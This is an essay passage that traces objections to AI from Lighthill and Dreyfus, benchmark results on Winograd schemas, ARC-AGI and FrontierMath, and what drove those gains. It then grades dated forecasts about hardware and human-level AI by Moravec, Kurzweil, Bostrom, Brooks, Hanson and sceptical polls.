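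Lighthill acknowledged that programs succeeded when people gave them a lot of detailed knowledge about one kind of problem, including estimates of which paths looked promising. One such program inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Chess programs played like experienced club players, which Lighthill credited mainly to the people who had written the formula for judging positions. He also examined Terry Winograd's program, which could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It needed a large computer to hold even a slow conversation, and he thought the combinatorial explosion would defeat attempts to extend the method to a much wider world. On this view, faster chips help only to the extent that people supply the knowledge for each field.

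Learned systems meet this objection by getting the guidance from training. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Training similarly teaches language models which next steps tend to be worth writing when they work through a problem. The possibilities still multiply, but the program looks at very few of them. Training therefore uses computing power to produce the kind of knowledge that Lighthill thought people had to provide, so hardware growth helps more than he expected. His objection still applies to problems unlike any that the network has learned from, because its guesses are poor there and it has to search more widely.

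### Dreyfus and unwritten know-how

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus attacked the assumption that all knowledge can be put into formal rules. He later distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. A cook can state that water boils at 100 degrees, but may be unable to explain how she knows a sauce is ready. Dreyfus thought most understanding was know-how, and that even stated facts depend on it. The rule that restaurant customers pay for their food has exceptions, such as a wrong order or a fire in the kitchen. A programmer who lists the exceptions needs more rules for when each one applies. People avoid this regress because they already have a sense of what matters in a situation.

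Lighthill's objection still allows exponential hardware growth to bring slow gains. Dreyfus's objection implies that faster hardware won't help at all as long as people have to write the knowledge by hand. The longest attempt to write it by hand was Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984. Its staff entered millions of everyday facts and rules over several decades, but the project never produced general common sense.

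Neural networks avoid the objection because programmers don't write out the knowledge these networks use. In 2007 Dreyfus said he had won, since AI researchers had given up on the old approach. But he also believed that know-how comes from having a body, goals and a culture, and a language model has access to these only through what people have written about them. The slow progress of robot hands fits that part of his argument. Tests of common sense can show how far written language makes up for the lack of a body.

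### The Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque proposed such a test in 2011 and named it after Winograd, whose thesis on the blocks program contained the model example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers know at once that "they" refers to the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators.

Every Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like this, in which changing a word or two switches the answer. Grammar doesn't help, and a program that always picks the more common noun will get one sentence of each pair wrong. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that a program could solve by counting how often words occur together on the internet. Guessing scores 50%, while people score more than 90%.

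In a 2016 contest, the best program scored 58%. By the end of 2019, researchers had reached 90% with a language model that they trained further on tens of thousands of similar sentences written by crowd workers. GPT-3 scored 88% in 2020 without this extra training. Nearly half of the test sentences appeared in its training text, but it did almost as well on the rest. In a 2022 paper, two of the test's designers and their colleagues accepted that machines had beaten the test but did not think the machines had acquired common sense.

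Dreyfus was right that people would not write the rules down. But larger models trained on more text learned enough of the background to pass, so more computing did help with a problem where he expected it to fail. The price-performance of chips roughly tripled between the 2016 contest and the 90% score, but that alone would not have helped the programs of 2016.

### What the ARC puzzles demand

A model that has read much of the internet may have seen something close to any question about everyday life. In 2019, François Chollet, then at Google, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every closed shape, and apply it to another grid.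 Solvers need only basic ideas about objects and geometry.

People take about 30 seconds on average to solve one of these puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules and takes people about five minutes. The designers tested ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every puzzle was solvable.

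ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and must discover the controls, the rules and the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's contest, predicted that the games would require new abilities such as exploration, memory and choosing goals. The games also pose a small version of Lighthill's problem, because in some of them the player can click on any of 4,096 cells, which allows 69 billion sequences of three clicks. The designers tested later levels with a million random moves to make sure that luck was not enough to solve them.

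A system's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes:

score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system takes and h is the number taken by a fairly good human player. Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25%. Later levels count for more, so a system that matched the person on the first of five levels and then got stuck would score 6.7% for that game. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games needs care. It had ten people try each game and kept only games that at least two of them finished, so the figure doesn't mean that a typical person finishes them all.

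| Version and date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 1, 2020 | contest winner | about 20% | – |
| 1, 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| 1, 2024 | best prize-winning contest entry | 53.5% | – |
| 1, December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% | $26 per puzzle |
| 1, December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% | $4,560 per puzzle |
| 2, 2025 | contest winner | 24% | – |
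| 2, December 2026 | contest winner | 91.25% | – |
| 3, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 3, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 3, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 3, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% | about $475 per game |
| 3, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's adapter | 99.9% | about $340 per game |

Scores on version 1 stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests. The early contest winners searched through combinations of hand-written operations, the method Lighthill had in mind. OpenAI's o3 raised scores sharply within months, though at a high price. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that people had solved the puzzles for about $5 per puzzle. OpenAI had also trained this o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles,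 and ARC Prize later reported that the o3 released to customers was a different model.

Models took much less time to do well on version 3. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below half a percent for both models. At that level, models were failing most introductory levels or getting through them very inefficiently. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra performed close to or above human level, depending on how the testers ran it.

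### One model, two scores

The last two rows of the table describe the same model in different harnesses. A harness is the software that sets what a model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize also reports that Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

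Some early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW objects in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the reasoning and compressing the history tripled Sol's results.

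The higher score is still fair, because the adapter uses features that any developer can switch on, and a person who lost their train of thought after every move would also play badly. OpenAI's adapter also worked on nearly every game, unlike harnesses designed for particular games. In the foundation's early tests, one of those harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

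The adapter also reduced the total cost by 28%. On runs that succeeded with both harnesses, TNW reports, it used about half as many tokens. The software thus produced a gain of 37 points while using less computing. Thinking longer about each move could also save money. With the standard harness, the whole test cost $26,098 at Astra's highest reasoning setting and $48,090 at its medium setting, because Astra made better moves at the highest setting and needed fewer of them.

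### FrontierMath and research mathematics

FrontierMath requires knowledge that very few people have. Epoch AI commissioned unpublished problems from mathematicians, each with an answer that a computer can check. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, can take a specialist weeks. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* repeats this figure, and OpenAI rounds it to 98%. The 2025 and 2026 scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI found errors in many problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026.

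OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has had access to a large share of its problems, so the score is less independent than it looks. Scores in company announcements can also change for other reasons. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that the FrontierMath score listed for a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave *Fortune* a more innocent explanation, that developers are still changing the model and the grading in the last hours before a launch. None of this could explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%, but it makes small differences between companies' models hard to trust.

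A system that gets the right answers to exam problems may also be unable to write proofs or discover anything new. Open problems are a better test because there is no answer to memorise, but someone has to check the solution. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, which anyone can confirm with algebra. Later that year, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician who maintains a list of Erdős's problems replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about, and the executive withdrew the claim.

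The claims of 2026 are much larger. In July, OpenAI stated that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture, from the 1970s, is that in any network that stays connected when any one link breaks, some collection of loops runs along every link exactly twice. OpenAI published a proof that mathematicians can examine, but its announcement is not independent confirmation. When it launched Astra, the company said that model had already helped to settle long-standing open problems. Some mathematicians now translate proofs into a formal language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, though people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

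Smaller systems have also improved. The Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit group in Vienna, reports in its own press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), that its open model with about 32 billion parameters would have earned a bronze medal at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The group publishes its models and test procedures, so others can test the claim.

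### What produced the jumps

Larger training runs explain the Winograd result much better than the ARC results. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, yet it scored close to zero on the first ARC puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the newest models still did poorly on those puzzles if they had to answer without working through the problem first. Chollet wrote after o3's success that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced such results, and that "further progress is about new ideas".

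The main new method was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out many attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The model gradually learns to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Researchers found in 2022 that language models reason better when they write down intermediate steps, and in 2024 OpenAI built this into its o1 model. Models improved most at mathematics and programming because a computer can easily check the answers.

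Inference compute then let the trained models use these habits. The two o3 results show its separate effect, since they came from the same model. Using 172 times as much computing raised the score by about 12 points, or 1.6 points per doubling. At a doubling time of 1.7 years, faster chips alone would take about 13 years to make that extra computing affordable. The rise from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7% was six times as large, so the change in training seems to have mattered more than the extra attempts. But reasoning uses much more computing than answering directly, and the two causes depend on each other.

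Outsiders can say less about Astra, because OpenAI credits years of work on initial training, reinforcement learning and making the model follow users' intentions without saying how much each contributed. Chip prices are easier to rule out as the sole cause. The table's last column shows how much more computing a dollar would buy over each period at the same 1.7-year doubling time.

| Test | Rise in best score | Time | Gain from chips |
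|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, language models | 5% to 75.7% | 7 months | 27% |
| ARC-AGI-2, contest entries | 24% to 91.25% | 12 months | 50% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | 0.5% to 62.7% | 5 months | about 20% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% to 97.6% | 14 months | about 60% |

In 2026 the true gain was probably smaller, since rental prices for AI chips rose. Even training compute, at its usual growth of 4.4-fold a year, would only have doubled in the five months between the first ARC-AGI-3 scores and Astra's. Percentages exaggerate how sudden the progress was, because scores on most tests follow an S-shaped curve. Steady improvement in ability looks like a leap once it reaches the difficulty of the questions. Even so, a computing gain of 20% to 60% would hardly have moved these scores if methods had not changed.

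The ARC-AGI-2 contest comes closest to holding computing fixed, because entrants have limited resources and no internet access. According to the Vienna group's press release, four of the 3,543 teams passed 85% in 2026, which nobody had done before. Better methods must account for much of that improvement. But the entrants also built on open AI models that other organisations had trained at great expense, so the contest does not show that large amounts of computing are unnecessary.

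Nobody could have run any of these systems without decades of chip improvement. But for several years, developers had enough computing power to train such models and did not know how to use it for unfamiliar puzzles. A forecaster in 2020 could not have predicted from chip prices how long that lag would last.

### What sceptics still dispute

The simplest doubt is that a model may have seen the test or something very like it, which is known as contamination. Even without exact copies, a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. The foundation believes this happened with the first two ARC versions, whether on purpose or not. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it noticed that the model's reasoning used ARC's code for colours, in which 3 means green and 6 magenta, although neither ARC nor the code appeared in the instructions.

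ARC-AGI-3's designers responded by publishing only 25 of its 135 games and making the hidden ones different in kind, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for Astra's score. Still, OpenAI had five months when it could have trained on games in the same style, and the ARC Prize Foundation had warned in the spring that training on similar games could raise scores without improving anything else. After the September test, the foundation called Astra meaningful progress towards general ability but declined to call it AGI.

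A second dispute is about whether these models reason at all. In 2025, researchers at Apple gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Solving it takes 1,023 moves with ten discs and more than a million with twenty. Beyond a certain number of discs, the models failed completely, even when the researchers supplied the method. Critics replied that the longest answers would not fit within the models' output limits, and that some of the other puzzles in the study had no solution. People also make mistakes when writing out thousands of moves, so failing at this is poor evidence that a system can't reason.

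Astra's play offers better evidence that models can reason. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of the game and planning moves. A system that works out the rules of a new game and uses them to plan is reasoning in most ordinary senses of the word. Dreyfus would have pointed out that rules are enough in these games because they have fixed mechanics and a definite goal. ARC Prize accepts that the games do not capture the open-endedness of real life.

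The objection that performance is uneven is harder to answer. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61 overall, the same as its predecessor and five points behind Fable 5.1, according to TNW. Astra gave false answers much less often on a knowledge test, but did worse than its predecessor on banking support, scientific programming and tasks with very long documents. The overall score is already out of date because the firm introduced a harder version of its index the next day. Still, the declines show that a large gain on one reasoning test does not necessarily improve performance elsewhere.

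But particular gaps can close quickly. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 scandalous, given that people reliably score above 90%. Astra reached 62.7% within two months. A sceptic who relies on a list of current failures has to keep updating it. Chollet defines the arrival of AGI as the point when nobody can still invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

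AI may be weakest at work that depends on knowledge outside its training data. In November 2026, Partly, a company that sells AI to car repairers, compared its own model with general ones, according to FenderBender's *Partly Tests Interpreter 3 Against Leading AI Models*. Given a vehicle's identification number and access to the web, the best general model named the exact variant of 4 in every 20 cars, while Partly's model managed 19 in 20. The gap was much smaller for finding the right part, where Partly's model scored 75%, Gemini 4 Argon 63% and Astra 62%. When the models suggested work missing from a repair plan, 37% of the Partly model's suggestions matched what the workshop later added, compared with 15% of Astra's.

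A company's test of its own product is weak evidence about who is ahead, but Partly's licensed data from more than 50 vehicle brands and its expert labelling of parts plausibly explain the difference. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge of a field and an exact way to check answers, and that both are expensive to supply. Its contrasting claim that domain knowledge does not limit human reasoning goes too far, since even a brilliant mathematician would order the wrong brake pads without a parts catalogue. The mathematician could, however, learn the trade on the job from a few weeks of messy experience, and none of these tests measures whether a model can do that.

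## How the dated predictions have turned out

A machine that could master a new game but not learn a trade would satisfy some forecasts of human-level AI and not others. Grading forecasts therefore requires a rule that treats optimists and sceptics alike. A forecast that something will happen by a certain year fails if the year passes without it, and a forecast that it will take at least a certain number of years fails if it happens sooner. Either forecast stays open until the event happens or the date passes. Predictions about computing power and AI ability need separate grades, since a forecaster can be right about how fast chips will become but wrong about what programs will be able to do.

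Some forecasts are hard to prove wrong. McCarthy's 1977 forecast of "five to 500 years" can't be shown to be too optimistic until 2477. Others come from doubtful quotations. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying there would be a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser finds so many errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", that the quotation shouldn't be used to judge Minsky's accuracy.

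### Moravec's moving dates

Moravec published dated predictions for more than thirty years. In 1976 he expected that within ten years $1 million would buy the computing power of a human brain, which he then put at about a trillion instructions a second. The Cray-2, one of the fastest computers of 1986, performed about 2 billion operations a second and cost more than $10 million. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) mentions a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that performed over 10 trillion operations a second for about $6 million, a record low. At that price, a trillion operations a second cost about $600,000, so the forecast came true about 17 years late.

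In the same account, Moravec remembers his mid-1970s plan as an Apollo-scale effort costing a few billion dollars. In the 1976 essay, he asks for a million dollars. He may be thinking of an earlier draft, but people easily remember their forecasts as more sensible than they were, so forecasts should be judged by their original text.

By the end of the 1970s he had given up on an AI Apollo project and now thought an effort like that of the weapons laboratories could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about twenty years. This was a good forecast. ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, passed a trillion operations a second at the end of 1996.

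Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, also predicted hardware well. He estimated that 10,000 supercomputers, costing $100 billion in total, would equal a person, and that prices would fall 10,000-fold in twenty years, so that a $10 million machine would be enough by the start of the 21st century. The Virginia Tech price, projected backwards, implies that $10 million bought a trillion operations a second by about 2000. He was too optimistic about specialised circuits, which he thought could cut the price to a year's salary within twenty years.

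The same essay predicts "truly smart machines by 2010", a date that is not based on chip prices. Moravec noted that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the neuron to the worm, another 300 million to reach simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach people. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and, in his view, semi-intelligent machines by 1980. He added another thirty years to reach 2010. The analogy gives no reason why the next step should take as long as the last, and no machine of 2010 came close to being truly smart.

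In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10 trillion operations a second and expected a $10,000 computer to match it by about 2020 or 2030. This time he was too cautious. A 2009 post from the Foresight Institute put the price of a couple of trillion operations a second at roughly $500, thanks to graphics cards. At that rate, 10 trillion would have cost about $2,500. Its author had expected machines on Moravec's scale to cost $1,000 around 2020 and admitted that he "hadn't reckoned on the remarkable advance" in graphics chips.

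In 1998 Moravec raised the target to 100 trillion and cut the budget to $1,000, yet his date stayed near 2030 because the price of computing had fallen fast enough to offset a target a hundred times as demanding. He expected programs to take longer than chips. He compared the growth of computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands and movement and social life on the peaks. He wrote that the water would cover the peaks within another half century at the 1998 pace.

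*Rise of the Robots*, Moravec's 2008 article in Scientific American, makes the forecast that is easiest to check. It predicted that by 2010 robots as big as people and about as clever as lizards would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Vacuum cleaners that map a house and empty themselves did later appear, as he described, but the general-purpose robot still does not exist. He expected a robot with human intellect by 2040, although the magazine's subheading says 2050. An Elon University database of old predictions records him saying in 1995 that by about 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots.

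| Year made | Computing power | Result | Ability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | a trillion a second for $1 million by 1986 | about 17 years late | no date | – |
| 1978 | a trillion for $10 million by about 2000 | right | truly smart machines by 2010 | missed |
| 1988 | 10 trillion for $10,000 by 2020–2030 | about ten to twenty years early | – | – |
| 1998 | 100 trillion for $1,000 before 2030 | right on graphics chips | all human skills by about 2048 | open |
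| 2008 | 100 trillion in a personal computer by 2028–2038 | early on graphics chips | household robots by 2010 | missed |
| 2008 | – | – | human intellect by 2040 | open |

His hardware forecasts became more accurate with practice, and those he got wrong after 1976 were mostly too cautious. Two of his forecasts about what AI would be able to do have reached their target dates, and both were wrong. The rest have target dates extending to the 2040s.

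### A brain's worth of computing for $1,000

The "right" in the fourth row depends on what counts as an operation. Nvidia's RTX 4080 Super, a graphics card for games, went on sale in January 2024 for $999. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs about 50 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or at least 100 trillion 16-bit ones. $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $1,900 in 2024, which leaves enough to buy the other parts of a working computer.

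Moravec, however, counted ordinary instructions, and a desktop processor at a similar price runs at roughly a million MIPS, a hundredth of his target. The laptop he cited in 2008 ran at 10,000 MIPS, so ordinary processors improved about a hundredfold in 16 years. At that pace they would reach 100 million MIPS around 2040, ten years late.

The graphics card is the fairer comparison because Moravec derived his target from the retina's work on images, and a graphics chip handles that sort of repetitive calculation very well. By that comparison, a home computer had the speed he asked for by 2024. But he also said the brain needs a megabyte of memory for every MIPS, or 100 terabytes in all, and the card has 16 gigabytes, about one six-thousandth as much.

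By then the leading model was GPT-4, which could write essays, translate and program, but by METR's measure it succeeded only half the time on tasks that take a person four minutes. It could not solve the ARC puzzles, and no robot could tidy a kitchen. GPT-4 also ran on far more than $1,000 worth of hardware. Training it on the graphics card would have taken more than 6,000 years even at full speed, by the usual outside estimate of its training compute.

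None of this refutes the 1998 forecast, which allowed about two decades between adequate chips and robots mastering the last human skills. It does count against reading the hardware date as the date of human-level AI. In the 2008 article, Moravec described the result that would prove him wrong. If greater computing power were not enough, he wrote, "specific animal or human skills" would elude robots even after they had enough power to match the whole brain. Manual dexterity is the obvious candidate for such a skill, but robots have had enough speed by his measure for only a few years, and he set no limit on how long programmers should have to produce these skills.

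### Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil

In 1993 Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 has not yet passed. Vinge gave no date for progress in chips, so there is no hardware prediction to check.

In 1998, Nick Bostrom took 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second as the plausible range for a brain. He expected the largest computers to reach the bottom of that range between 2004 and 2008 and the top between 2015 and 2024. He expected leading AI laboratories to have similar power within another ten years. These hardware predictions were correct. IBM's BlueGene/L passed the lower figure in 2005, and China's Sunway TaihuLight had a peak speed above the upper one in 2016. By 2020, OpenAI was training GPT-3 on a cluster with an even higher theoretical peak, in 16-bit arithmetic. Bostrom also argued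 that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century, a prediction that remains open until 2033.

Kurzweil did worse on chips. In 2001 he predicted that around 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, his estimate for one brain. In fact, $1,000 bought about a two-hundredth of that, counting 16-bit operations on a graphics card. He had assumed that the doubling time for computing power per dollar would keep shrinking, but it did not. At a doubling time of 1.7 years, chips would reach his estimate in about 13 years.

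Kurzweil was wrong about the price of chips, but his forecast of what machines will be able to do is still open. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, praise its clarity, since it states that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". In that test a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when it was told to play a character. Kurzweil has a bet on the question with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that give each judge about two hours with each candidate. That is a far harder test, so the 2025 result is encouraging for him but doesn't settle the question.

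### The sceptics' dates

Sceptics have made fewer dated predictions, but some can now be judged. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet several computer scientists that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won in August 1978, though by a narrower margin than he expected, according to Moravec's essay of that year. The best program won one serious game against him and drew another. In 1963 Claude Shannon expected no spectacular results from simulated networks of neurons for a decade or two, and he was also right.

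In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, 42% said adult human-level machines were more than fifty years away. They were right, since no such machine existed by 2022. The 27% who said twenty years or less were wrong, as were those who said twenty to fifty.

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist in Princeton and a keen Go player, made the best-known mistaken prediction by a sceptic. Shortly after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, he told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than nineteen years later. Hut was right that the brute force behind Deep Blue would not carry over to Go, but he made his forecast as if no other method would turn up.

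It is too early to judge the forecasts from two polls of experts. At AI@50, a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, organisers asked participants when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one per cent said in more than fifty years, and another 41% said never. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the field's main American society when superintelligence would arrive. He used Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none said within ten years, 7.5% said ten to 25 years, 67.5% said more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

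The survey respondents who ruled out superintelligence within ten years were right. Etzioni presented the answers as showing that 92.5% of respondents saw superintelligence as beyond the foreseeable horizon. That overstates the result, because someone who expected it in 2045 would also have chosen "more than 25 years".

| Forecast | Comes due | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957: a computer will be chess champion within ten years | 1967 | missed by 30 years |
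| I. J. Good, 1962: machines will take over the hardest scientific problems by 1978 | 1978 | missed |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved within a generation | 1990s | missed |
| Levy, 1968: no program will beat him within ten years | 1978 | right |
| 42% of computer scientists, 1972: more than 50 years to human level | 2022 | right |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 2030 | open |
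| Hut, 1997: Go may take a hundred years | 2097 | wrong in 2016 |
| 82% at AI@50, 2006: more than 50 years, or never | 2056 | open |
| Allen and Greaves, 2011: still no singularity in sight by 2100 | 2100 | open |
| 92.5% in Etzioni's poll, 2016: more than 25 years, or never | 2041 | open |

Sceptics have done better on the forecasts that have closed, but only a handful have, and the count is not quite fair to either side. An early breakthrough would immediately prove "not for fifty years" wrong and "within fifty years" right, while the opposite results would take the full fifty years. The first results from recent long-range forecasts will therefore be sceptics' failures and optimists' successes, whichever side is better at forecasting. The older rows, whose deadlines have passed, are better evidence. The failures among them have little to do with faster chips, since Simon, Good and Minsky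 did not derive their dates from a price curve.

In 1961, Minsky, then 33, thought machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and John Pierce asked whether he would live to see it. Neither man did. Pierce died in 2002 and Minsky in 2016.

### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published the most detailed sceptical list of dated predictions, covering self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel. He labelled each event "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. In January 2026 he judged that the predictions had "held up pretty well" and had been slightly too optimistic overall.

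That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) settled seven predictions ahead of their dates and left 19 open, including five marked "not in my lifetime". For example, he ruled out a robot that gives old people several kinds of physical help by 2028, because nobody has reliably demonstrated even one kind. He ruled out, on similar grounds, robots that carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door, and both judgments seem likely to hold.

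Brooks grades his own predictions, and some of his grades are open to dispute. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as a success, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. But language models are deep learning, in the usual sense of neural networks with many layers, so the prediction, read strictly, is unfulfilled. He also predicted that the press would report the limits of deep learning by 2018 and the end of its era by 2020. The press did run such stories, but the era did not end.

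Brooks treats driverless taxis inconsistently. He predicted that fifty large American cities would not have them before 2028, and he now counts Waymo's service when judging that prediction, even though people can advise its cars remotely. Counting Waymo makes the prediction more likely to fail, but he will probably still be right, since Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. He also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area, and he lists that prediction as open. But Waymo's passengers already choose where their trips start and end, so the prediction is still open only under the strict definition, which requires cars that never need human help, and has failed under the relaxed one.

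A "no earlier than" prediction can also fail only if the event comes early, so a long row of successes shows that Brooks was not too pessimistic but is little evidence that his dates were close. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, were "wildly optimistic", yet he expects to mark both as "not wrong" when the years arrive. His "by" predictions are riskier, and one of them, regular suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, has failed. He claims success on both predictions he settled in that part of the list when he introduces it, though further down he concedes that he was too optimistic.

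Brooks's predictions about what won't happen in his lifetime have a different problem. One is that no robot will have "any real idea about its own existence", or understand people as a six-year-old does, but he gives no test for either. A language model can already talk sensibly about its own situation and other people's motives, and in 2049 he could still reply that it has no real idea of either. He also declared one lifetime prediction settled decades early, when the last company building a hyperloop, a train in a vacuum tube, went out of business. That is reasonable, but someone could still build one before 2050.

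Brooks's list is still a useful corrective. He predicted the slow spread of driverless taxis much more accurately than car companies did in 2018, and his caution about household robots has held up. His least accurate predictions are about software that learns from data, which Hut also got wrong.

### Extrapolating from the distance covered

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed a way to forecast AI without chips. Ask people who have worked in a field for twenty years what share of the distance to human ability it has covered in that time, then assume the same speed for the rest. If a field covers a share f of the distance in t years, then

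years remaining = t × (1 − f) / f

In 2012, Hanson estimated that the areas of AI he knew best had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the rest would take another 380 years if the true figure was 5%, or 180 if it was 10%. He concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the formula to two sets of answers and counted the years from 2020. The calculation assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

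| Who answered | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 experts whom Hanson asked between 2012 and 2017 | 372 | 2392 |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2016, all | 36 | 2056 |
| – at least 20 years in their subfield (8 people) | 142 | 2162 |
| – at least 10 years | 86 | 2106 |
| – less than 10 years | 24 | 2044 |

Hanson asked only people with twenty years' experience, which explains part of the gap between 372 and 36. The mix of fields probably matters too, because his sample included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, older parts of AI that the survey of machine-learning researchers left out. The exact figures are unreliable because one group had eight people and the other about fifteen.

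The assumption of constant speed matters far more. Two-thirds of the researchers surveyed in 2016 said progress in their subfield was accelerating, as did four of the nine people who answered that question for Hanson. Suppose a field's speed doubles every ten years, so that it covers one unit of distance in the first decade and two in the second. If those three units are 5% of the way, 57 remain. The field would cover 4, 8, 16 and 32 units in the next four decades, a total of 60, so it would arrive in about 39 years instead of the 380 implied by constant speed.

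Acceleration would also explain why veterans gave longer estimates. If most of the progress came recently, someone who joined ten years ago saw nearly as much of it as a twenty-year veteran, in half the time. AI Impacts mentions another possibility, that newcomers overrate the progress they have seen. The answers are also not very consistent with each other. Researchers who described their area as machine learning in general gave answers that implied human-level performance in 32 years, while the answers from those in narrower subfields implied 44, although the whole field should not reach that level before its parts.

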